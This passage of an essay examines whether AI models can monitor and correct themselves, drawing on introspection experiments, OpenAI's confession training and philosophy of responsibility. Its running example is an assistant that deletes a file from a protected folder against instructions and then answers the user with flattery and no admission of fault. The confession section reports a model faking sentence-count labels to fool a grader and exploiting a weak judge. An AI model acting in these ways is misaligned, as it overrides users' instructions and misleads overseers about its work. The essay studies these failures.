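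The Second Chance Game tests whether a model knows what it would say. Ackerman told the model that its earlier answer was wrong, without showing it that answer, asked for a different one, and checked whether the new answer differed from the recorded one. Because any change of wording makes models change some answers, he compared the results with a version in which he told the model that its response had been "lost in transmission". Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. For three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, he ruled out random guessing, picking implausible options and added noise as explanations for the changed answers on both of the question sets he analysed in detail.

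Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested 20 newer models on six benchmarks to see whether a model that is more confident than another also performs better. They found no significant evidence that it does. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which items were hard and differed mainly in how hard an item had to be before they reported low confidence. Mathematics was only an apparent exception, because reasoning models were trying to solve the problem before answering the question about their confidence.

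That is a sensible thing for an assistant to do, even if it isn't what Moran and Whiting wanted to measure. A more worrying result is that a simple statistical classifier, using surface features of the models' written reasoning, beat the median model's repeated judgements on half of the benchmarks. The reasoning contained signs of uncertainty that the final yes or no did not reflect. Training can help. According to *Metacognition in LLMs*, researchers have improved the match between models' expressed and actual uncertainty by rewarding accurate self-assessment.

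Better confidence estimates could have helped the user with the receipts. An assistant that was only 60% sure that a path lay outside the protected folder might have asked before deleting anything. But the estimate would have to cover whether the deletion was allowed. The assistant may have been rightly certain that the file was a duplicate and never considered permission.

### Reports about internal states

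Some experiments test self-monitoring against the model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong et al., 2025) adapts neurofeedback, a neuroscience technique in which people watch a live readout of their brain activity and learn to change it. The researchers showed Llama and Qwen models sentences about moral and immoral acts, each labeled 0 or 1 depending on where the model's activations for that sentence fell along a direction the researchers had chosen. The model then had to predict the label for a new sentence.

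Language models got better at monitoring a direction in their own activations with more examples, especially when the direction tracked the difference between moral and immoral acts. They did worse when the direction had no clear meaning, and their performance stayed well below what an ideal observer of the activations could have achieved. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor a small part of their own processing.

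*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested a simpler explanation, that a model can predict the labels from whether the sentences are moral or immoral, without monitoring its activations. Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before computing the direction. The new labels still came from the model's activations but no longer corresponded to morality, and the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell almost to what it would have scored by always guessing the more common label. Simple classifiers that saw only the input, before the network had processed it, also matched or beat the model on the directions without a clear meaning.

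They raised the same doubt about *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), in which models predicted how strongly they would hold to a remembered fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, when the prompt said it was Rome. A classifier given only the words "France" and "Rome" scored 57% on one version of the task, compared with 48% for Gemma 3 27B. The original study also altered the model's internal state and found that its reports shifted. This is better evidence, because reports based only on the input would not be expected to shift, though altering a network's internals can disturb many kinds of answer.

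These tests are meant to establish privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that others lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can notice without observing your own behaviour. It contrasts this with an experiment in which a model wrote a sentence and then correctly identified its own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. Song and colleagues later found that models judged their own temperature no better than that of other models, since the evidence was in the text and available to anyone.

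Results on other tasks are more favourable. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour, and it did so better than a second model with the same information. Singh and colleagues accept this as privileged access, but note that the model may simply have been simulating its own response. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes from such studies that privileged access is possible for some tasks in favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

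### Planting a thought

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) ruled out clues in the input by changing the model's internal state directly. To obtain a pattern for "dust", for example, he recorded a Claude model's activations when a prompt asked it about dust, and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then added this pattern to the model's activations while it answered whether it detected an "injected thought".

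To succeed, the model had to say that it detected an injected thought and name the concept. It had to report the detection before mentioning the concept, so that it could not infer the injection from its own reply. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best settings, and it never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. When Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, only 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the concept.

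Other researchers have since repeated the experiment on models whose weights are public. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used 821 concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used 500 and also traced the parts of the network involved.

| Model and study | Detected an injection | Detected and named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | no separate figure | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
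| Qwen3 235B (Lederman and Mahowald) | up to 53.9% | up to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Lederman and Mahowald) | up to 31.7% | up to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*) | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B without its refusal direction (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*) | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the teams injected concepts at different strengths and depths, and Lederman and Mahowald left out incoherent replies. Still, both of their models detected injections much more often than they named the concept correctly. When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time. If it had partly read the injected concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to that concept. Lederman and Mahowald infer that models can detect that something is unusual without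 reliable access to what it is.

Even the evidence for detection is weaker than the absence of false alarms suggests. With an injection at one of the better settings, Qwen also said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported the injection itself more often than this, so Lederman and Mahowald think that some of the detection is genuine. But at many other depths in the network, the model was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

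Singh and colleagues added a condition they call "gaslight", in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but nobody altered its activations. Four open models often reported an injection anyway, even when instructed to distinguish prompting from injection. Their reports seem to track irregularity in general rather than injection specifically. Such monitoring would probably have missed the deletion in the Receipts case, since deleting a protected file need not involve any unusual processing, and the network may have processed it like dozens of other deletions.

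The bottom row of the table shows how much these reports depend on training. The researchers suspected that developers teach models to deny having thoughts, so they removed a direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests. Detection rose roughly sixfold, with some false alarms. Before any training as an assistant, Gemma had claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials, whether there was one or not. In another model family, the ability to tell trials with an injection from those without appeared only after the model was trained to favour the better answer in pairs. If a model fails to report something about itself, that is therefore weak evidence that it has no internal trace of it.

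Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to accountability because it tests whether a model treats an act as its own. He forced a model to give an irrelevant one-word reply, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the reply an accident. Lindsey calls the share of replies it disowns the "apology rate". When he also planted the concept of bread in the model's activations from before the reply, it was more likely to say that it had meant the reply, and it invented a reason.

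The experiment suggests that the model at least sometimes uses a record of what it was about to say. If so, an assistant's claim that it never meant to delete a receipt could be some evidence of what it intended. The experiment also shows how an assistant could sincerely take responsibility for something it had not chosen and explain it with a reason that played no part in what happened.

Models can give false explanations even without tampering. Ji-An and colleagues cite earlier work in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using several parallel processes, one of which estimated that the sum was near 92. When asked how it had found the answer, it described steps it had not used. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) surveys other studies in which researchers planted hints in prompts, and models used the hints but acknowledged them in their written reasoning only a minority of the time.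 Similarly, in experiments by Nisbett and Wilson, people confidently gave reasons for their choices that demonstrably had not caused them.

### Does any of this count as introspection?

On what some philosophers call the lightweight account, a system introspects if it represents its own current mental states and can use that information to control its behaviour. Zakharova objects in *Missing the Subject* that such functional self-monitoring is too common to be introspection. Her example is a smart heating system whose thermostats monitor each room, adjust to one another and send updates to the owner's phone. The human body also monitors itself when it sweats or fights an infection, but we don't call that introspection.

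The lightweight account does not require a system to represent its states *as* mental. If a defender excludes thermostats because their states are not mental, the same process could therefore count as introspection in one system and not in another. Zakharova adds that if the thermostats' readings happened to correlate closely with a person's mental states, that person could "introspect" by checking the thermostats.

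Lindsey's definition of introspective awareness offers a better reply. He requires a report to be accurate, to depend causally on the state it describes, and to get its information internally, without the system reading its own output. The system must also register the state as its own before putting it into words. The person checking the readouts fails the requirement to get the information internally. The heating system plausibly fails the last requirement, because it converts a temperature into a message without representing anything about its own measuring.

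This narrower definition of introspection makes it harder to show that language models introspect. Lindsey says he has only indirect evidence for the fourth condition. Singh and colleagues describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number inside the network passes a threshold. Such a rule could detect injections reliably without being introspective. So even if Zakharova's examples do not refute a stricter definition, her challenge to the evidence stands for now.

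For accountability, what a monitor detects matters more than how introspective it is. A monitor as simple as a thermostat that reliably flagged every instruction the assistant had overridden would be more useful to the user than a richly introspective system that detected only odd thoughts.

Perhaps more importantly, Zakharova also argues that genuine introspection leaves no doubt about *whose* state one is reporting, whereas a model that judges its temperature from a piece of text could just as well be judging another model's. An assistant that learns about the deletion by reading the conversation is in the same position as any other reader. But people also learn what they have done from records, and someone who finds a forgotten promise in her sent emails still has to keep it.

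Zakharova also doubts that there is a lasting subject to hold accountable, since different hardware may handle each step of a conversation and the text is what connects the steps. That problem would remain even if the model's reports were perfect.

### Correcting answers without help

Detecting an error is useful only if the model then does something about it. Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, argued that language models lacked both monitoring and control, the process that corrects the errors monitoring finds. They attributed several kinds of bias to this lack, such as giving more weight to a claim that the training text repeats, even if every repetition comes from the same article. Their argument was theoretical, but experiments at the time also gave reasons for pessimism.

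In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues asked models to review their answers and revise them if necessary, without telling them whether the answers were right. GPT-4's accuracy on school-level word problems fell from 95.5% to 89% after two rounds. Some earlier studies had reported improvements, but the experimenters had in effect done the monitoring themselves, by using the answer key to stop the revision once the model got the answer right.

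Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same errors either in a model's own answer or in a user's message. On average, 14 models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own answers that they could correct in a user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this failure rate by 89.3%, so the models evidently had the knowledge they needed. Tsui suggests that the human demonstrations used in training rarely show someone correcting their own mistake, whereas reinforcement learning on final answers rewards corrections that lead to the right answer. The older results are therefore a poor guide to current reasoning models, which are trained with this kind of reinforcement learning.

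In both studies, the experimenters knew which answers were correct, but people disagree about the standard for moral self-correction. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested prompts that told models to avoid bias, and sometimes also asked them to reason first about how to do so. Models with at least 22 billion parameters could reduce their bias when told to. But in a test of which pronouns the models used for people in various occupations, different instructions could steer them towards either neutral usage or matching the actual employment statistics.

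The models therefore corrected towards the standard set by the researchers' instructions. The choice of standard affects what counts as a mistake. For example, Scholten and colleagues cite findings that models associate "he" with prestigious jobs such as doctor three to six times as often as "she", which exaggerates the real imbalance in employment. A model that checked itself against employment statistics would correct only the exaggeration. If a pronoun should not depend on someone's job, the remaining imbalance is also a mistake, and checking against the statistics would not find it.

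### Training a model to confess

A more direct approach is to train models to report when they break instructions. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) explains how OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce these reports, which OpenAI calls confessions.

1. The model answers a user's request. A reward signal scores the answer for many things at once, such as correctness, helpfulness, style and safety.
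2. A system message then asks the model for a report on that answer.
3. In the report, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
4. A separate reward model scores the report for honesty alone, by checking whether the list is complete, the assessment accurate and the uncertainties covered.
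5. Training applies this second reward only to the report. Nothing the model admits can raise or lower the reward for its answer.

Scoring the confession separately from the answer removes a reason to lie. If admitting a shortcut lowered the answer's score, training would favour models that took the shortcut and hid it. OpenAI researchers quoted by Willison (2026) compare the confession to an "anonymous tip line" on which the model can turn itself in for a reward and still keep what it gained by misbehaving.

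In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whether or not the count was right. These labels might have fooled a careless grader, but the model reported in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI tested the method on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI's wording suggests that this is a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong, so we can't tell from it what share of breaches went unreported. The model would have concealed or missed about one breach in 18 if it had misbehaved in 80% of cases, but more than one in five if it had misbehaved in only 20%.

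In a further experiment, OpenAI trained a model using a weak, easily fooled judge for both its answers and its confessions. The model learned to exploit the judge in its answers, so their true quality fell. Its confessions, however, became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all of its breaches. Telling the truth was apparently an easier way to satisfy the judge than inventing a consistent story. OpenAI describes the idea that honesty is easier as a key assumption of the method, and calls its evidence preliminary because the training was small in scale.

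Other work suggests that this kind of honesty can extend beyond the cases used in training. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned models to admit factual errors when asked. The models also became more likely to admit to hidden objectives the experimenters had given them in quite different tasks.

OpenAI stresses that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it. Confessions also go to whoever requests the report, which in the Receipts case would probably be the company that runs the assistant. The company's engineers might read that the assistant had violated the instruction about the folder, while the user had still been told only "Great observation."

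The confession could in principle cover that reply too, since the model is supposed to list implicit instructions as well as explicit ones. But in almost all the breaches the model failed to confess, the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake. Rewarding honesty does little to prevent these omissions, because the model's report already matches its own assessment. If neither the model nor the judge classifies a compliment as the wrong answer to a complaint, the model will leave it out of the confession and still get full marks.

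## Whether reflection can supply its own standard

A second round of review doesn't fix an incomplete list of errors if it only checks whether the first round was done properly. Suppose the assistant checks that it restored the right file, that its tone was friendly and that it told no lies, and then checks that it did those checks properly. The reply "Great observation" passes both rounds because acknowledging its mistake was never on the list.

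The assistant could do better if it had another standard to draw on. If it accepts that someone who breaks a promise should admit it, it might notice that overriding an instruction resembles breaking a promise, and extend the rule to cover it. John Rawls called this kind of mutual adjustment between general principles and judgements about cases the search for reflective equilibrium. Reflection can therefore extend and repair a standard, but philosophers disagree about whether it can do so without relying on standards from elsewhere, and about whether approving of a standard on reflection gives it any authority.

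### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) is a classic account of what reflection adds to a person. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug, and a second-order desire is a desire about one's desires. Frankfurt was mostly interested in second-order volitions, in which someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. His unwilling addict wants the drug, also wants to abstain, and wants to act on the desire to abstain. When he takes the drug anyway, he is in a sense acting against his own will. Another addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has the same craving but doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

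An engineer could build a system with a similar structure, in which one process proposes replies and another ranks them. If Frankfurt is right, the second process might give the system a point of view of its own. Gary Watson's objection in *Free Agency* (1975) gives a reason to doubt this.

1. Frankfurt identifies what an agent stands for by looking at which desires she wants to act on.
2. But a second-order volition is itself a desire.
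3. An agent can have conflicting second-order desires, or not care which of them wins, just as with first-order desires.
4. So a desire does not gain the authority to speak for the agent merely by being about another desire. It is one more contender in the conflict.

A man may be ashamed of wanting to rest because his parents despised idleness. He wants to stop wanting rest, but he might be better off losing the shame instead. A third-order desire could settle the matter only if it had authority that this second-order desire lacked.

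Watson's alternative appeals to what the agent values. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent with the racquet without seeing any good in it. He uses his values to decide which desires to disown. This account is more plausible than counting levels, but it means he already has a standard when he starts to reflect.

In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt answered the threat of an endless series of levels with the example of someone doing arithmetic. She adds up some figures, checks the total, and could keep checking. She can stop without being arbitrary once she is confident that further checks would give the same answer. Someone who endorses a desire can likewise be confident that more reflection would not change her mind.

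That deals with the regress, but it doesn't make the endorsement authoritative. The person doing arithmetic is right to trust the agreement between her checks because there is a correct total and her method tends to find it. The assistant with three items on its list could be just as confident that a tenth review would agree with the first, and still not have given the user an acknowledgement.

### Faults that the checker shares

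In *On Reflection* (2012), Hilary Kornblith argues more generally against giving reflection a special status. He mainly disputes the idea that a belief is justified only if the believer has examined it.

1. The reason for examining our beliefs is that the processes that formed them may be unreliable.
2. Reflection is another psychological process. It produces beliefs about our beliefs, and it may be unreliable too.
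3. If possible unreliability means that we must examine a belief before relying on it, we must also examine the beliefs that reflection produces.
4. The same requirement applies to that further examination, and so on without end.
5. So unless none of our beliefs is in good order, some of them must be in good order without examination. Reflection is valuable when it makes us more reliable, and it has no value of this kind when it doesn't.

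One of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments supports the second premise. Shoppers choosing the best of four identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but nearly all denied that position had affected them. A shopper who checked herself for bias would probably have found none and become more confident.

A defender of reflection can answer that a checker need not have the same faults as the thing it checks. Whether this helps depends on how the faults overlap, which a little algebra makes clear. Let *b* be the share of all errors that no check can detect, because the standard leaves them out. Let *m* be the share of the remaining errors that a single check misses. If the checks miss errors independently of one another, the share left after *k* checks is

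b + (1 − b)mᵏ.

Suppose each check misses 20% of the errors it could detect. If the standard is complete, so that *b* is 0, three checks leave less than 1% of the errors. If the standard omits 30% of errors, 44% remain after one check, 33% after two and 31% after three. More checks cannot bring the figure below 30%.

Changing the viewpoint can lower *m* for a language model, as Tsui found by placing the same errors in a user's message. But this works only for errors that are already errors by the model's own standard. There is also little evidence about what further levels of monitoring would add. *Metacognition in LLMs* reports that researchers have yet to study whether models can monitor their own monitoring.

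Kornblith can accept all of this, including that a second look often helps. He denies that it helps merely because it is reflective. The algebra supports his view, because any independent check would work as well.

### A cruel man who approves of himself

In *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (1987), the philosopher Susan Wolf describes someone whose standard is at fault. JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator, spends his childhood at his father's side, admires him, and grows up to share his values. As an adult he sends people to prison, torture or death on a whim, and nobody forces him to. When he asks himself whether he wants to be this sort of person, he answers that he does.

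Wolf argues that JoJo satisfies both Frankfurt's condition, since he acts on desires that he wants to act on, and Watson's, since he values what he does. Yet she doubts that he is responsible for his cruelty, because his upbringing left him unable to see that it is wrong. If she is right on both points, approval on reflection is not sufficient for responsibility. Wolf adds a condition that she calls sanity, which includes the ability to recognise and appreciate what is right and wrong. JoJo cannot acquire this ability by reflecting harder, because he would be reflecting with the same values.

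Many people reject the second claim. Faraci and Shoemaker (2010) put JoJo's case to ordinary people and concluded that the participants' intuitions do not support Wolf's verdict. Some philosophers also think that his victims have good reason to resent him, because he treats them with contempt, wherever he learned it. The example matters here mainly because JoJo examined his own standard and wrongly found it satisfactory, which is true whether or not he is to blame.

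Christine Korsgaard gives the most ambitious reply in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), where she argues that reflection can supply a moral standard if one carries it far enough. In outline, she says we act for reasons only because we value ourselves under some description, such as friend, teacher or son. We could not treat any of these roles as a source of reasons unless we also valued our own humanity, meaning our capacity to set ends and act on reasons. Since she thinks reasons are essentially shareable, she concludes that we must value the same capacity in other people.

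G. A. Cohen objected that a Mafioso could value himself as a man of strength and honour, and find on reflection that he must kill. Korsgaard replied that his sense of obligation is real but limited, and that reflection has its own rule, which is to continue until no further question arises. If the Mafioso followed that rule, he would come to value humanity and give up his code. This argument is weakest where it moves from valuing his own humanity to valuing everyone else's. JoJo can value his own capacity to set ends while caring nothing for that of his prisoners. To show that he is inconsistent, Korsgaard needs the premise that their capacity gives him reasons as his own does, and JoJo denies that premise.

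Even if her argument succeeds, it gives us only moral norms. Social norms depend on what people expect from one another, so reflection alone can't reveal whether a complaint about a deleted receipt calls for an apology, a refund or a phone call from a manager. A self-monitoring system could discover that it was unsure and ask, but it would then be getting the standard from someone else.

JoJo's case also bears on meta-reflection, the capacity to keep doing one's best as one's limits change. Fleig-Goldstein allows that a system can be committed to any end, including one it ought not to have. If JoJo keeps finding ways to be cruel when circumstances obstruct him, he is committed to cruelty. But because he has no commitment to the norm against cruelty, he counts as incompetent and not morally accountable under Fleig-Goldstein's scheme, which is much the same as Wolf's verdict. Better monitoring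 would not help on either view, because JoJo is already very good at what he is trying to do.

### Acting well against one's own judgement

JoJo's reflection leaves a bad standard in place. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck does the right thing in spite of his reflection. He is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that slaves are property, so he thinks he is wronging Jim's owner and resolves to turn Jim in. He sets off in a canoe to do so, but when two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, he says white. He then feels ashamed because he thinks he lacked the courage to do right.

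Nomy Arpaly uses the episode in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) to argue that reflective approval is not necessary for acting well.

1. Huck deserves moral praise for protecting Jim.
2. He acted against his own considered judgement about what was right.
3. He protected Jim because, during their time together, he had come to see him as a person like himself, and this is the feature of Jim that makes protecting him right.
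4. So someone can respond to moral reasons, and deserve praise for it, without recognising them as moral reasons.

The third premise is the controversial one. Jonathan Bennett's *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974) had described Huck as torn between a bad morality and his natural sympathies. If Huck merely had a warm feeling that happened to lead him to do the right thing, we can be glad he had it without giving him much moral credit. Arpaly thinks Huck had more than a feeling. He has talked with Jim for days and heard about his hopes and fears, and this has changed how he sees Jim, although he never puts the change into words.

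Arpaly's opponents can still say that Huck needed to reflect, because sympathy alone is a poor guide. He draws no general lesson from protecting Jim. He works out that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up, and decides from then on to do whatever comes handiest. We can't be sure that he would protect a runaway he had never met, and if Jim's owner demanded an explanation, he could not give her a good one. The objection is serious, but Arpaly can concede much of it, because someone may need reflection to act well consistently, or to justify herself to others, without needing it for every good act.

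Better monitoring brings conduct closer to whatever standard the monitor uses, so it can make conduct worse if the standard is bad. By his own standard, Huck made a mistake when he did not hand Jim over, and he noticed it almost at once. If he had been better at catching and correcting such lapses, he would have done so. Similarly, an assistant that checks its replies for warmth and usefulness may replace a blunt admission of fault with a compliment.

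### Whether monitoring already needs norms

Tadeusz Zawidzki and Rémi Tison argue that metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking, depends on normative cognition. By this they mean the ability to tell correct thoughts and behaviour from incorrect ones, and to regulate oneself and others accordingly.

The idea belongs to a wider theory of social life called mindshaping. Mindshaping theorists argue that we attribute beliefs and intentions to one another partly to make people easier to predict, by holding them to shared standards. Psychologists often assume that we do it mainly to predict what people will do. If a colleague says she believes the meeting is at three, we can predict that she'll turn up at three, but we can also ask why she thinks so and complain if she arrives at four. Zawidzki and Tison hold that metacognition involves the same norms. When the colleague notices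 that she has contradicted herself, she also thinks that she has to give up one of her beliefs.

Human metacognition seems to be social in this way. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how people consider the stakes and the social context when deciding how confident to sound, or whether to give a judgement at all. A doctor who thinks a patient probably has a certain disease may tell a colleague over lunch, but order another test before saying anything to the patient. She is equally confident on both occasions, but that confidence is enough to justify telling the colleague and not the patient.

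Animals pose a problem for the thesis that metacognition requires normative cognition, if the thesis covers every kind of metacognition. Hampton (2001) let two rhesus monkeys decline some memory tests before seeing them, in exchange for a smaller but certain reward. The monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose to take than on those he forced them to take, which suggests that they could tell when they remembered. They are unlikely to have learned this by holding one another to standards of good memory. The thesis is safer if it covers only metacognition in which someone applies a concept such as *mistake* or *unjustified* to her own thinking.

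The evidence from language models points the same way. Ackerman's games and the experiments on injected concepts found weak but measurable monitoring, so *Epistemological Fault Lines* goes too far when it concludes that models "lack metacognition entirely". Either the models have some normative attitudes, or this much monitoring doesn't require any. There are also signs of influence in the opposite direction, as *Metacognition in LLMs* reports that prompting models to monitor their own reasoning can make them better at working out what other people think. That result is compatible with the common root Zawidzki and Tison propose, but it does not show that the root is normative.

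They also claim that developers have not built normative attitudes into models because doing so would mean giving them substantial ethical and political status, not because of any inherent technological obstacle. A system that could hold us and itself to norms might be entitled to something like the standing of a person, which would make it uncomfortable for a company to sell it as a tool.

The conflict they describe is real, but that doesn't show that it explains what developers have done. We would also need evidence that somebody knew how to build normative attitudes and chose not to. Fleig-Goldstein gives a reason to doubt that anyone knew how. Engineers design causal systems, and it isn't clear what sensitivity to a reason would be in causal terms. He also cites Millière's criticism that present training produces only "shallow alignment". Models learn to refuse certain requests and repeat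 certain safety phrases, but they can't reason through a conflict between norms in a new case, so an attacker can exploit a conflict between honesty and harmlessness. Developers plainly want to fix that weakness, so its persistence is better evidence of technical difficulty than of political caution.

Others who take the mindshaping view worry more about the consequences of success. Dorsch (2025), in *Mindshaping and AI*, considers how a social robot might learn to align its behaviour with changing social norms and achieve a degree of norm-based self-regulation. He ends by warning that trying to cultivate moral responsibility in artificial agents could destabilise our own moral practices. His concern and Zawidzki and Tison's argument are both about what we would owe or concede to such a system, and neither depends on showing that developers have been holding back.

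### Learning the standard from text

A language model may not need a built-in standard. Language models have learned from a great deal of human writing about promises, insults, excuses and apologies. On this view, a model has already picked up our standards, and the remaining task is to get it to apply them to itself.

The main evidence that reflection can supply its own standard is the quality of models' moral advice. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* claims that a leading model's answer to a moral problem, personal or philosophical, will almost certainly be more sophisticated and sensible than most people's. It also counts the models' handling of unsafe requests, over millions of users, as evidence of a kind of normative reasoning. The first claim is believable, but a person who asks for advice has already noticed that there is a moral problem and described it. The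 assistant in the Receipts case had to notice for itself, during a job about disk space, that a complaint about a file was also a complaint about its own conduct.

Surveys of the research are less favorable. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) collects findings that models apply social norms and moral values inconsistently, and links this to their learning from text rather than from experience, as people do. *AI Awareness* (2025) reports that models can follow explicitly stated norms but lag behind people, especially on norms from parts of the world that the training text covers poorly. It suggests that static text may leave out the live feedback through which people learn how to behave. These surveys mostly describe older models, so the same gaps may not remain. Inconsistency is also a weak objection to learning from text in particular, since people, who learn from experience,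 are inconsistent too.

Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, studied metanorms, the largely unwritten expectations about who will respond to a breach of a norm and how. The models they tested, which included GPT-5.2, expected more punitive and interventionist responses than people did. Doing nothing is the most common response in most social contexts, and often the appropriate one, but the models were biased towards action. The models also left out emotions that would show an observer to be personally implicated in what had happened, so the observers they described only condemned.

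One plausible explanation is that text is a biased record. People tell stories about the time someone made a scene on the train, and rarely about the many times everyone looked away. A model that learned mostly from such stories would expect scenes too often. If that's the cause, developers could correct it with better data, such as surveys of what people actually do, so the finding doesn't prove that a model can't learn a standard from text. It does show that a model can know the rule and still be wrong about how people treat someone who breaks it.

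A model that has learned the standard may also have learned only to conform to it. *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (2022) distinguishes conforming to norms from participating in them, and argues that language systems of the time could only conform, because developers optimised them for accuracy. On its account, a participant implies whenever she speaks that this is how one should speak, and she must be ready to explain herself and accept correction. The paper allows that a system which kept a coherent set of norms, used them to explain itself and reacted to corrections would go some way towards participation. Today's assistants do at least some of these things within a conversation.

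Still, if text can supply the standard, this supports self-monitoring less than it may appear to, because the standard would come from the people who wrote the text and the developers who chose which parts to reinforce. Like JoJo, the model would get its standard from others, though from much better sources. It could then use reflection to find inconsistencies and apply what it had learned to new cases, and it might not need reflection for anything more.

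### Frontal damage and psychopathy

Human cases can help distinguish knowing a norm from noticing that one has broken it and from caring that one has. Neurologists have studied people who seem to have lost one of these but kept the others.

Saver and Damasio (1991) tested one patient, known as EVR. He had been a successful accountant until surgery to remove a tumour damaged the lower middle part of both frontal lobes. His intelligence remained high, but he lost jobs, went bankrupt and divorced twice. Saver and Damasio asked him to think up solutions to social problems, foresee the consequences of actions, plan the steps to a social goal, predict how social situations would turn out and reason about moral dilemmas. He did as well as comparison subjects or better.

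So a person can have an intact standard and be able to reason with it, yet still behave badly. We can't tell from EVR's case which further capacity he had lost. Damasio's explanation is that such patients lack the bodily feelings that normally mark some options as bad before we have finished thinking about them. If so, they fail to use the standard when making a choice, but may still notice afterwards what they have done.

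Beer and colleagues (2006) found better evidence that monitoring was the missing part. They compared three small groups: people with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex (the area just above the eyes), people with damage to the side of the frontal lobes, and healthy people. Participants talked to a stranger and disclosed things about themselves. Those with orbitofrontal damage knew the norms about how intimate to be with a stranger, but broke them without realising it. Beer and colleagues then showed the participants videos of themselves, and the orbitofrontal patients felt embarrassed only after watching.

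This is about as close as the human evidence comes to supporting self-monitoring. The patients needed only to see what they had done, but the video would not have worked if they had not already had the standard and the capacity for embarrassment. Their embarrassment after watching it also may not have led them to behave better in the next conversation, with no recording to watch.

Psychopathy seems to involve a different deficit. Blair (1995) compared ten psychopaths with ten other men in secure hospitals in Britain, using a test that psychologists had developed for children. He told them stories about moral transgressions, such as one child hitting another, and conventional ones, such as a child talking in class. Most people, including young children, say that talking would be fine if the teacher allowed it but that hitting would still be wrong. The psychopaths did not draw this distinction.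 They also mentioned the victim's welfare less often than the other men did when explaining why an act was wrong.

Psychopaths therefore seem to lack part of the standard. Surprisingly, their mistake was to treat conventional rules as if they too held whatever the teacher said. Blair suggested that they may have wanted to show how well they had learned the rules, as someone hoping for release might. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) prevented this strategy from working by telling 109 imprisoned offenders how many of the acts on a list were moral violations, so that nobody could do well by condemning everything. The offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the acts, although IQ and some components of psychopathy did. The researchers concluded that there is too little evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

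If they can know it, they probably don't lack monitoring. A man who lies to cover up a theft has kept track of what he did and knows that others would object. The more natural explanation is that the victim's suffering doesn't matter to him as it does to most people. But a good score on the sorting task is weak evidence of moral understanding, since people can pass by remembering how others classify things. A language model's good answers about ethics are weak evidence for the same reason.

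Anderson and colleagues (1999) studied two other patients, adults whose frontal lobes were damaged before they were sixteen months old. They behaved badly in much the same way as people injured as adults, but unlike EVR they also did poorly on tests of social knowledge and moral reasoning. Both came from stable homes with attentive parents, so they must have heard the rules many times. EVR had thirty-odd years to learn the rules before his operation. He seems to have lost some capacity that people need to learn the standard but not to keep it. Two patients are too few to establish that, and a language model may be able to learn in a way that no child can.

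A deeper problem also limits what we can infer about models from any of these people. Brain damage removes something from a mind that otherwise developed normally, or would have, and researchers can compare the patient with healthy people who share the rest of his make-up. A language model never had the parts that the patient lost, and the parts it does have are quite unlike those he kept. Its compliment to an angry user may resemble the behaviour of someone with orbitofrontal damage but have a cause with no human counterpart, such as training on ratings from people who liked compliments.

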